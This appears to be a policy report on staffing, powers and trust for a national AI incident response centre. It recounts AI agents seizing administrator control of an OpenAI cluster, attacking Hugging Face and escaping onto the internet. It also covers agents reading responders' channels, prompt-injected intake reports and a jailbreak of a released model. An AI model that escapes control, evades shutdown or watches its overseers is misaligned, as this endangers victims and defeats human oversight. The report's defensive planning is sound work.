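The objections to a shutdown switch are much stronger when the switch is meant to cover all AI. No single system runs every model, and people hold copies of open-weight models on their own machines. A shutdown order would only stop those who complied with it, so a criminal with a stolen copy could carry on. The switch would also attract attackers, who could use it to cause a worldwide outage. Agents might interfere with it too. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster at OpenAI, so a switch must not sit on machines that agents can reach.

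Shutting down a model could cause severe collateral damage. Thapa and colleagues point out that operators of essential services may depend on AI models that their suppliers control. They recommend safe fallback arrangements, which operators have to build and practise before a shutdown. A shutdown would also take models away from the people responding to the emergency. Investigators at Hugging Face and METR needed AI to get through the agents' records, and OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work.

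The best argument for a switch that stops many AI systems at once is that agents from several developers might work together, or many models might share a dangerous weakness, and stopping them one at a time would give the rest time to react. But a few companies run most frontier models, so a centre could get much of the benefit by agreeing with them on a joint stop that covers named models and spares essential services. In a drill, each company could halt a harmless test workload during the same conference call, and the centre could record how long the last one took.

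## Staffing a centre around the clock

A joint stop requires someone to answer the phone at each company and at the centre, even at night or at a weekend. A 40-hour working week covers only 24% of the hours in a week. The intrusion at Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and by Sunday 19 July OpenAI's agents had taken control of a group of the company's servers. The model that reached the internet in September also did so on a Sunday.

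### What one seat costs

A year has 8,760 hours. If one person works about 1,700 of them, after holidays, sickness and training, a centre needs about 5.2 people (8,760 ÷ 1,700) to keep one seat filled all year. The 1,700 is an assumption, and the actual figure varies between countries and employers.

A serious emergency requires at least three roles. An intake officer answers and logs reports, a technical lead works out what the model is doing, and a legal and liaison officer knows what the centre may ask for and whom to call. Staffing all three roles around the clock would take about 15.5 people.

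The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, puts the full cost of one technical post at CAISI at about $350,000 a year, of which $195,200 is salary. At that rate, staffing one seat around the clock would cost $1.8 million a year and staffing three would cost $5.4 million, more than half of CAISI's $10 million appropriation. Most of that money would pay people to wait, since only about one report a week needed escalating in the earlier example of 1,000 reports a year.

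On-call staff do other work during the day and keep a phone beside them at night. The table is based on six people sharing each on-call role, so each is on call one week in six.

| Arrangement | Full-time shift staff | People sharing on-call duty | Who responds at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three roles awake | 15.5 | 0 | All three immediately |
| Intake awake, the others on call | 5.2 | 12 | Intake immediately, the others once they wake |
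| Everyone on call | 0 | 18 | All three once they wake |

On-call duty leaves trained staff free to investigate cases during the day, though it does not reduce the number needed. The middle arrangement looks like the best value for a national centre, because the intake officer can warn a victim while the on-call staff are getting up.

An old CERT/CC contact sheet, *CERT Contact Information*, lists a "24-hour hotline", which staff answered from 8.30 to 5; the rest of the time they were on call for emergencies. Cisco's *Computer Security Incident Response Team* says that the company's team generally keeps business hours. Those hours suit a software flaw that nobody is exploiting yet, since the report can usually wait until morning, but they are much less suitable for an AI agent that is already inside someone's network.

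A centre could also share the night desk with another team. Cisco Press suggests that if IT staff are on site outside office hours, they can take the calls and alert the response team only when necessary. But the person at the desk may not recognise an AI incident, as happened with OpenAI's email to Services Australia.

A night shift alone would have made little difference to that email, because it went to a mailbox that staff checked once a day. A small centre that cannot afford night shifts could still gain a lot from software that phones someone whenever a report arrives.

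### When incidents overlap

The table assumes one emergency at a time. To estimate how many incidents a centre will have open at once, it can use Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues. The average number open equals the average number that arrive each week, multiplied by the average number of weeks each one stays open:

L = λ × W

Suppose, using invented figures, that 0.7 serious incidents reach the centre each week and each lasts three weeks. The centre would then have an average of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 incidents open at once. The arrival rate is about 36 incidents a year, between the 58 reports that the first screen escalated in the earlier example and the 13 that passed the second check.

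An average of 2.1 conceals busy periods. If incidents arrive at random and independently of one another, the number open at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, which gives these shares:

| Incidents open | Share of the time |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 or more | 16% |

The last row comes from 1 − e^(−2.1) × (1 + 2.1 + 2.1²/2 + 2.1³/6) ≈ 0.16, or about eight weeks a year. If each incident occupies two technical analysts, the six who share the on-call rota can handle three incidents at once, and the centre is short of analysts for those eight weeks. With ten analysts it could handle five and would be short only 2% of the time. But the four extra analysts would cost about $1.4 million a year and the centre would need them less than a fifth of the time, so it would do better to borrow them.

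The length of incidents matters as much as how often they occur. If each incident lasted six weeks, an average of 4.2 would be open at once, and four or more would be open 60% of the time. Overloaded analysts also work more slowly, so cases last longer and overlap more.

Real incidents would probably cluster more than random ones, as the discoveries that followed Hugging Face's disclosure did. For a centre with a similar average load, 16% is therefore probably a low estimate for busy periods.

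### The first 72 hours

A draft framework from August 2026 sets out who should do what in the first three days. It is an unreviewed proposal on an internet forum, and its author presents it as an early attempt meant to draw criticism. It divides the time into four overlapping periods:

1. *Up to 6 hours.* The developer saves logs and model versions, restricts access to the evidence and, if possible, pauses the affected part of the service. It records what happened before trying to explain it.
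2. *6 to 24 hours.* The developer tests competing explanations, and an independent evaluator with access to the evidence checks its account.
3. *24 to 48 hours.* More experts assess how serious the problem is. Officials then decide, for example, whether to halt the model or warn other developers and foreign governments.
4. *48 to 72 hours.* The authorities tell the public whether access has been paused, who is investigating and when to expect the next update.

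The draft rightly puts evidence first, since resets had wiped parts of many transcripts before anyone outside OpenAI saw them. It also calls for a preliminary report that separates observations from inferences, gives a confidence level for each conclusion and records disagreements. Such a report would help an official who has to decide at night whether to ask for a model to be withdrawn.

But its timetable for warnings is too slow. The July agents spent about two days attacking Hugging Face, so a warning sent on the second day might have arrived after they had finished. The version below adapts the draft to a centre's three roles and schedules the warnings earlier.

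| Hours | Intake officer | Technical lead | Legal and liaison officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Verifies the sender, opens a log, wakes the others | Tells the developer what to save and what to pause | Warns known victims and other developers |
| 6–24 | Links related reports | Reads transcripts, tests whether the behaviour recurs | Asks cloud providers for help, briefs officials |
| 24–48 | Takes reports from newly discovered victims | Writes the preliminary report | Presents the options to officials and records their decision |
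| 48–72 | Answers enquiries, updates the log | Checks that containment has worked | Agrees the public notice and the time of the next one |

Some of these tasks take a whole shift. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that the red team at the UK's AISI, which attacks models, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Repeating such a test after a developer has added a filter could take just as long.

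Three days contain nine eight-hour shifts. One on-call person per role can cover the first night, but has to sleep the following day and can't take the second night. A single emergency therefore needs at least three people per role, and two emergencies at once would use up the whole rota of six. The team can also lose information at each change of shift, so the outgoing lead should write down what the team knows, what it only suspects and whom it has promised to call back. Passing the case to a partner centre in another time zone would spare staff the night shift but make that handover harder.

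### Channels the model cannot read

The responders' messages need protection from the system they are investigating. An agent with administrator access to a developer's servers may be able to read the company's email and chat and learn when staff plan to cut it off. A model may also receive the plans without breaking in, if it powers an assistant that summarises meetings or searches the company's documents.

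The centre and each developer should therefore agree beforehand on a separate channel. It could consist of phones and laptops that have never used the developer's login system, with accounts at a different provider and every AI assistant switched off. Each side should keep a printed list of the other's phone numbers. If a caller asks for something drastic, such as deleting a machine, the centre should hang up and ring back on the listed number, since software can now imitate a colleague's voice.

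Ordinary email can remain in use for harmless matters. If all messages suddenly stopped, an agent that was watching might notice that too.

On-call staff need the same equipment at home. Classified evidence is harder to handle on call, because an analyst may have to travel to a secure room to read it. A centre that expects many such cases should pay for at least one cleared person to be awake on the premises.

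### What existing bodies can tell us

CERT/CC started with five core staff and does not seem to publish a current headcount. Full-time core teams are common among response bodies with national or international coverage, according to Jisc's *Staffing models for incident responses*, a guide for British universities and colleges.

The AI institutes give a better idea of how many specialists a government can hire. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, while the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In the summer, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as its US counterpart, CAISI. That would put CAISI at about 30 people by the newspaper's count, and perhaps more by AISI's. CAISI has since lost people, and by November it had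 no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Few staff at either institute are likely to have agreed to work nights, since they mostly test models and do research. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an enlarged CAISI+ with 80 to 150 technical staff and a separate directorate for emergency response, but its breakdown of staff by function does not list that directorate. Keeping three seats filled around the clock would take between a tenth and a fifth of the technical staff.

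Exercises could show whether such numbers are enough. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through possible emergencies, and NDTV reports that the scenarios AI companies are considering include a swarm of agents escaping from a test environment. But neither OpenAI nor any government appears to have published the findings of such an exercise. A centre should publish at least the timings from its own exercises. A useful exercise would begin without warning on a Sunday night, while the staff already had three cases open, and continue past the first shift change.

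### Hiring and borrowing people

Few people have experience responding to frontier AI incidents. Gruetzemacher notes that most of the research directly concerned with managing a loss of control is about a year old. The Software Engineering Institute's *What Skills Are Needed When Staffing Your CSIRT?* explains that qualified responders are hard to find even for ordinary computer security, so teams sometimes train their own.

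Pay also makes hiring harder. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. The New York Times reports that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies to do what some call a "tour of duty". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, used the same phrase when he told Congress in July how hard it was to compete with private employers. Security clearance is another obstacle in Britain. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that the process is slow and restrictive, and can keep experts who have not lived in the UK for long out of classified discussions.

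Short tours are a reasonable way to attract people who would not give up a laboratory career for good, but they require constant training. If staff stayed for two years and needed six months before they could take a shift alone, a quarter of them would be in training at any time. To have 17 people ready, as in the middle arrangement above, the centre would need to employ about 23, not counting managers or the borrowed analysts. That is not far below CAISI's entire staff.

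Borrowed staff could cover the busy periods. US agencies can lend one another people without charge, and a federal law also lets them borrow people from universities and some other outside bodies. The Institute for Progress considers such loans too piecemeal to staff even a small version of CAISI. Loans would better suit a centre with a permanent core, because it would need the extra people for only a few weeks a year. The borrowed staff would have to train with the core team beforehand, and their employers would have to promise to release them at short notice. CISA may have few people to lend, since it has lost many staff.

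AI developers have the most relevant specialists, but a secondee from a developer may have to recommend withdrawing that company's model, or may learn about a rival's weaknesses before returning to the company. Barring secondees from their employer's cases would solve only part of the problem, because the few frontier developers are nearly all rivals. Secondees should therefore come mainly from cloud companies, universities, independent evaluators and other government bodies. Developers' engineers could still explain their own systems to the centre without taking part in its decisions.

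A general ban on former laboratory employees would have excluded AISI's chief technology officer, who used to lead a team at OpenAI. In April the White House removed Collin Burns as director of CAISI after learning that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. He had been in the post for four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, so it is a poor model for handling conflicts of interest.

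AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, set a better precedent by selling his early investment in Anthropic after he joined. A centre could require everyone it hires to do the same, including selling shares in former employers. It would have to settle this before making an offer, because selling can mean giving up a lot of money. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in May 2026.

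### AI systems as responders

AI models can already do some of the work that would otherwise require more people. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a system that writes a response plan for a particular incident. According to the paper, these plans typically run to two or three pages, whereas conventional playbooks often exceed 40, and the operator checks the plan instead of sifting through logs. The system is meant to support decisions, not carry them out.

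This could save a great deal of time, but the centre would still need a technical lead on duty at all hours. Someone has to notice when a convincing plan is wrong, and that takes as much expertise as writing the plan. METR's investigators were slow to spot some of their model's mistakes even when they weren't handling an emergency.

A model would be most useful at intake, where it could read every message as it arrives and compare it with open cases. That might let a small centre put all its staff on call. But anyone can write to the intake desk, including an attacker or an agent, and a message could contain instructions meant to make the model dismiss it. The model should therefore be able to raise a report's urgency and wake someone up, but only a person should be able to lower the urgency or close the case.

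The centre should not rely on a single developer's model for any of this. It may have to investigate that model or ask for its withdrawal, and would then lose the use of it during an emergency. An open-weight model on the centre's own machines, like the one Hugging Face's staff turned to in July, would be a sensible backup even if it were less capable.

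## Legal powers to compel information and restrict a model

A well-staffed centre can ask a developer to hand over its logs or withdraw a model, but the developer may refuse unless the law requires it to comply. Four legal powers are relevant: to demand documents, to demand access to a model for testing, to order a restriction, and to punish non-compliance. The centre can learn what the developer already knows from its documents, and testing the model can reveal problems the developer has missed. Only a restriction order, which limits, suspends or withdraws a model, stops the harm directly.

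The European Commission has all four powers. The American and British governments rely on older laws that legislators wrote for other purposes.

| Power | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Commission, under Article 91 of the AI Act | General investigators such as the Federal Trade Commission, in their own fields | General regulators, in their own fields |
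| Demand access for testing | AI Office, under Article 92 | Nobody; CAISI tests by agreement | Nobody in normal times; AISI tests by agreement |
| Order a restriction | Commission, under Article 93 | Commerce Department, if its reading of export law is right | Ministers, in a national emergency |
| Punish | Commission, with fines under Article 101 | Commerce Department and courts, for breaches of export law; states, for unreported incidents | Courts, for breaches of emergency regulations |

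### How the European powers work

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, according to the Commission, its AI Office received information from developers and discussed their safety practices with them. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) summarises these powers.

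Suppose the AI Office learns of a jailbreak that makes a popular model help with attacks on power grids. It could take four steps:

1. *Documents (Article 91).* The Commission requests the technical records that the developer has to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. It must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.
2. *Testing (Article 92).* If the documents are not enough, or if the model may pose a large-scale danger, the AI Office can evaluate it after consulting a board of member states. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to run the tests.
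3. *Restriction (Article 93).* The Commission can request that the developer correct a breach of its duties. If the evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern", it can request measures to reduce the risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. *Fines (Article 101).* A developer that deliberately or negligently breaks the rules, or ignores any of these requests, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It first sees the Commission's preliminary findings and may reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

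For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, because that exceeds €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. Fines of this size put considerable pressure on developers to comply with "requests" under Article 93, although the Commission cannot switch off a model itself.

The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before each of the first three steps. If the developer offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. In an emergency, this could be more useful than a recall if the commitment can be made binding within a day and the recall would take a month.

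The procedure suits an investigation better than an emergency. Under Article 94, which borrows from EU product safety law, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In urgent cases, the Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards. It is less clear whether the Commission could request a recall before completing an evaluation, because Article 93 mentions the evaluation only in connection with measures to reduce risk. The Commission should settle this before an emergency occurs. Like the EU's reporting duties, these powers may not cover a model that its developer has never put on the European market.

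On 1 September the Commission announced that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients, and it left out some developers because it had already been in close contact with them. The requests appear to rest on Article 91. If so, the companies have to answer truthfully or risk a fine.

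### The order of 12 June

The United States has no law like the EU's AI Act, but in June its government took two frontier models off the market in one evening.

Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for selected partners who used it to find and repair software flaws. Amazon researchers then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told federal officials, including the Treasury Secretary, about the research.

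Officials phoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June, and the two sides disagree about what happened next. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official complained that the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that the officials had given no details in the first call and asked the company to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes. Gizmodo instead links the 90 minutes to the formal order. That order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

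The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. It threatened criminal and civil penalties. Because Anthropic could not check nationalities, it disabled both models for everyone. Checking account holders' nationalities would not have been enough, because many companies build such models into their own products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a customer's foreign staff could reach the models indirectly through coding tools or automated systems.

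Anthropic complied but objected that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that no developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. The company still wants government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". One security researcher quoted by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, argued that a company that markets its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

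On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, but his letter did not mention any change for Fable 5 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). He lifted both restrictions on 30 June, and public access returned the next day.

### Was the order lawful?

The Commerce Department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Rules based on that act let it tell a company privately, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China, but has never sent one this broad.

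The letter fits the law badly in two ways. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. The letter also treated the use of a model as an export. The rules do count the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 exchanges text with Anthropic's servers and never sees the weights. The department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology was not a release of it.

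The department could reply that users can gradually extract a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. *Harvard Law Review* has a good answer, which is that the export rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable code with a foreigner in the country as an export, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the original code. The possibility of distillation should therefore not count as a release either.

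Handing over the weights, by contrast, probably would count as a release, according to *Harvard Law Review*. Export law is therefore better suited to stopping a developer from giving a copy to a foreign company than to making the developer take a model off its own servers. It helps little once the weights are public, because the rules exempt widely available software.

No court has ruled on any of this. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order. Legion dropped the case once access returned. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right, in his letter of 30 June, to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so it is not neutral, but it quotes the relevant passage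 in full.

### Other American powers

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which takes nearly the opposite approach. It invites developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before the models go to trusted partners. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes the executive order's statement that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The two documents do not strictly contradict each other, because this disclaimer limits only what the executive order itself authorises, not powers under other laws.

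The June letter probably made it harder in practice for companies to opt out of the voluntary scheme. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance with the executive order.

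Two older emergency laws could help with parts of an incident. One, the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets the President make companies fill defence contracts before other orders and control the distribution of scarce goods and services. It also lets the government demand records from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on the training and testing of their most powerful models, under an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A future president could use it to obtain documents again, or perhaps to secure computing power for an investigation. It would be a poor basis for withdrawing a model, because Congress wrote it to get things made and delivered. Most of the Act also lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.

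The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies when the President declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The President could use it to stop American cloud companies from renting chips to a foreign group that had stolen a model's weights. It does not suit an agent that escapes from an American laboratory and attacks an American company. The Act also bars controls on "informational materials", which, according to *Harvard Law Review*, arguably include a model and its answers.

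### Britain's emergency law

By autumn 2026 the British government had not introduced a bill on frontier AI. Its broadest emergency powers come from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to welfare includes deaths and disruption to energy, water, money, health services or communications, so a severe AI incident could qualify.

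Ministers can then make temporary regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament if the emergency is happening or about to happen, the regulations are necessary to deal with it, and the need is urgent. The regulations expire after 30 days, or sooner if either House of Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them.

If agents were disabling hospital computers, ministers could probably order British network companies to block the service the agents ran on, and the developer's London office to hand over documents. Forcing the developer to stop a model running on servers in California would be much harder. New offences created by the regulations cannot carry more than three months in prison, which may not deter a large foreign company.

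The high threshold is appropriate for such sweeping powers, but it means the Act can't be used to respond to early warnings. An agent that reaches the internet against the rules is not a national emergency, even if it may cause one a few weeks later. The law that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposes would fill this gap, but without the 2004 Act's high threshold, it would need other limits to prevent overuse.

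### What a sound restriction order needs

An order is worthwhile as long as the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

p × H × r > c × t

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, H the harm it would cause, r the share of that harm the order would prevent, c the order's daily cost and t its length in days. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5% chance of $1 billion in damage and the order would prevent 80% of it. The expected benefit is $40 million. If the shutdown costs customers $5 million a day, it is justified for eight days. If attackers can get nearly the same help from another model, so that the order would prevent only 10% of the damage, it is justified for one day. The formula is crude, since officials can seldom estimate these numbers well and some harms have no price, but it yields five requirements:

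- *An objective trigger.* Officials have to establish how likely and how serious the danger is, and whether other models offer the same help.
- *A stated reason.* The developer can then correct a factual mistake or offer a repair.
- *The narrowest scope.* Restricting one function or group of users reduces the cost and may prevent just as much harm.
- *An expiry date.* The cost rises every day, and better evidence usually arrives within days. The order should end unless someone can justify renewing it.
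- *Fast review.* Someone who did not issue the order should check it before most of the cost has built up.

The June order fails all five, although not equally badly.

There was no published threshold for how serious a jailbreak had to be, and the letter cited military intelligence instead of the jailbreak. The facts are still in dispute. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, which would have been a good reason to act. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The government lifted the order after Anthropic blocked one technique, which fits Anthropic's account somewhat better.

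The letter gave no specific reason, so Anthropic had to infer from phone calls what it was supposed to fix. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls it a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts".

The order's scope was both too narrow and too wide. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, while Anthropic's foreign engineers could not use the model to help repair it. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the reported bypass concerned safeguards on Fable 5, so the partners who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws lost a defensive tool.

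The letter had no expiry date, and the restrictions lasted 18 days. There was no quick way to challenge them, and courts offered little help because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the usual statute on judicial review of government agencies. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asks who could restore access, by what criteria, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and whether the department had followed the notice procedure that the law requires for new controls on emerging technology.

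The order's only success was stopping both models within hours. A better order could have worked just as quickly. It might have required Anthropic, for 72 hours, to use an older model instead of Fable 5 for requests to examine code. It might also have described Amazon's technique and called for CAISI to test rival models before any renewal.

The European and British powers do better, though neither has an ideal combination.

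| Requirement | EU, Article 93 | UK, Civil Contingencies Act |
|---|---|---|
| Objective trigger | Partly: a recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate" | Yes, but too high for early warnings |
| Stated reason | Yes | Yes, ministers must specify the emergency |
| Narrowest scope | Allows limits short of withdrawal | Regulations must be proportionate |
| Expiry date | None in the article | 30 days |
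| Fast review | Hearing by the Commission, afterwards if urgent | Parliament, within seven days |

### Limits first, or powers first?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that fear of AI will lead officials to claim emergency powers before there is an emergency. Its argument concerns state governors, but much of it applies to national governments too. Many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any man-made event that threatens life or property. These laws let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property, and a governor could use all of these powers in an AI incident that called for only one.

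Cato wants emergency declarations to depend on verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved, and not on a developer's warning alone. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short time, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also rule out the most sweeping tools for AI incidents. Cato's evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days. Both changes came only after governors had used the powers.

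Others worry more about having no power when they need it. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to a CyberScoop opinion piece opposing the bill, it would let CISA order frontier developers to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Lieu argues that more capable models are getting better at escaping their controls (Office of Rep. Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, 2026). He notes that OpenAI's agents were loose on the internet for four days.

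Timing is a good argument for his side. The agents spent about two days attacking Hugging Face, and no legislature could have debated and approved a new power in that time. A government without a suitable law may also act before it has one. In June, one government used an export rule about military intelligence to deal with a jailbreak.

Cato agrees that legislators should set the rules before a crisis. The remaining disagreement is about how much evidence the first order should require. Waiting for independent findings would have taken too long in July, when METR and Redwood began investigating more than two weeks after the attack ended. But if an official can issue an order without any findings, they can repeat the mistakes of June.

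The law could require more evidence the longer an order lasts. A senior official could restrict a model for 72 hours on reasonable, written grounds. Extending the order to 14 days would require an independent technical assessment and a judge's approval, and any longer extension would require a full hearing with the developer. A court seems better suited to deciding on extensions than the legislature, which Cato prefers, because the order concerns one company and depends on disputed facts. The official who issues the order need not work for the response centre, and there may be reasons to keep the centre's reporting desk out of enforcement.

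Three days would have been enough to test the main claim in June. Anthropic had already compared Fable 5 with other public models by the evening of the order, and government testers could have repeated the comparison over the weekend. If they had got the same result, the order would have expired on Monday evening instead of lasting another 15 days.

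## Voluntary trust, and how neutral security centres lost it

A developer that fears a restriction order may hesitate to report the incident that could lead to one. CERT/CC cannot issue orders, yet people have sent it reports since 1988 because it keeps them confidential, offers help or warnings in return, and does not punish anyone. Each of these conditions has failed at some point, at CERT/CC or at other bodies that collect reports.

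Even a small doubt about confidentiality can stop a company from reporting an incident. Suppose a company would save $50,000 in investigation costs by telling a centre about a break-in, but would lose $5 million if the news got out. Reporting is worthwhile only if the company thinks the chance of a leak is below 1%.

### Reports in, little out

Until 2000, CERT/CC generally published a flaw only once a fix was available (Schneier 2001, in *Crypto-Gram*). Vendors could therefore take as long as they liked, and some flaws went unfixed for years. Administrators of affected machines heard nothing in the meantime, even if they had reported the flaw themselves.

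In 1993 Bugtraq, a public mailing list, began to carry the details that CERT/CC withheld. Todd (1994), in *Re: Pro Disclosure*, wrote to the list that he and his colleagues no longer bothered reporting flaws to CERT/CC. In his view, CERT/CC was satisfied once it had secretly told the participating vendors about a flaw, whether or not they fixed it. He wrote that CERT/CC could read the mailing lists like everyone else if it wanted to hear about new flaws.

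Vixie (1994) defended CERT/CC in the same thread. He thought it was useful if it told vendors about a flaw before everybody knew. But in the sequence he described, attackers were usually exploiting the flaw before anyone told CERT/CC, and some vendors ignored the warning. Secrecy then kept the details from most defenders as well as from the remaining attackers. Three years later, Cox (1997) complained in *Announcement* that CERT/CC still did too little to publish important reports when vendors failed to supply adequate fixes. His example was a flaw, more than a year old, in Sun's Solaris operating system.

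CERT/CC responded by setting a 45-day deadline for disclosing vulnerabilities, which Hernan (2000) announced on Bugtraq itself in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. People who reported flaws now had a date by which they could expect their findings to be made public. Vendors could still negotiate the timing, but the final decision would depend on the interests of the whole community. ZDNet UK (2000) wrote that the change might end a dispute of more than a decade, although CERT/CC still refused to publish code for exploiting flaws.

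An AI response centre could not promise such a date for a no-patch incident. But after each 45-day review of a secret case, it could tell the reporter what the developer had done and why the case was still secret. This would take one phone call, and it would have addressed much of Todd's complaint.

### Selling the head start

The deadline also created a valuable 45-day period in which only insiders knew about a flaw. In April 2001 CERT/CC and a trade association, the Electronic Industries Alliance, launched the Internet Security Alliance, which offered companies early warnings for $2,500 to $70,000 a year, depending on their revenue. According to *Cashing in on Vaporware*, CERT/CC had previously given such warnings to the Defense Department and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government. Paying members would generally hear about threats 45 days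 before the public.

CERT/CC anticipated the objection that it was favouring paying customers. In a fact sheet reprinted in International Information Programs' *New Private-Sector Internet Security Alliance Launched* (2001), it explained that it could not spend government money on new services for private companies, so the companies had to pay for them. Public advisories would remain free. Members would sign non-disclosure agreements and let CERT/CC use their data in public warnings, so the public might learn more than before.

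This was a fair answer to taxpayers, but it overlooked the people who reported flaws without being paid. *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT* reports that NGSS, a security firm with 11 employees, learned from a vendor that government departments already knew about six unpatched flaws it had shared with CERT/CC. Its co-founder, Mark Litchfield, accused CERT/CC of profiting from the firm's work. He refused to report more flaws unless CERT/CC signed an agreement not to give sponsors early access, and said it had declined because the sponsors would not allow it. NGSS had 28 advisories waiting for fixes, and CERT/CC knew about only those six.

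Jeff Carpenter, CERT/CC's manager, replied that the policy had been public for more than two years and that some operators of important systems ought to hear first. He was right on both points, but NGSS had not read the policy as consent to a sale, and charging a fee selects recipients by their budget. A small water company may need a warning more than FedEx, which was a full member of the alliance. The complaints also gave a competitor an opening, as *Secunia Moves to Displace CERT, SecurityFocus* reported. Before people submit a report, an AI centre should tell them who will see it, and it should choose early recipients by what they can do to reduce the harm.

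Every extra recipient also increases the risk of a leak. In March 2003 someone using the name "hack4life" posted several unpublished CERT/CC reports on a public mailing list, followed by another in June. CERT/CC had sent the drafts to software makers in confidence, so the source may well have been among them. If each of ten recipients has a 1% chance of leaking a draft, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%, and with 50 recipients it is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

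### The Tor affair

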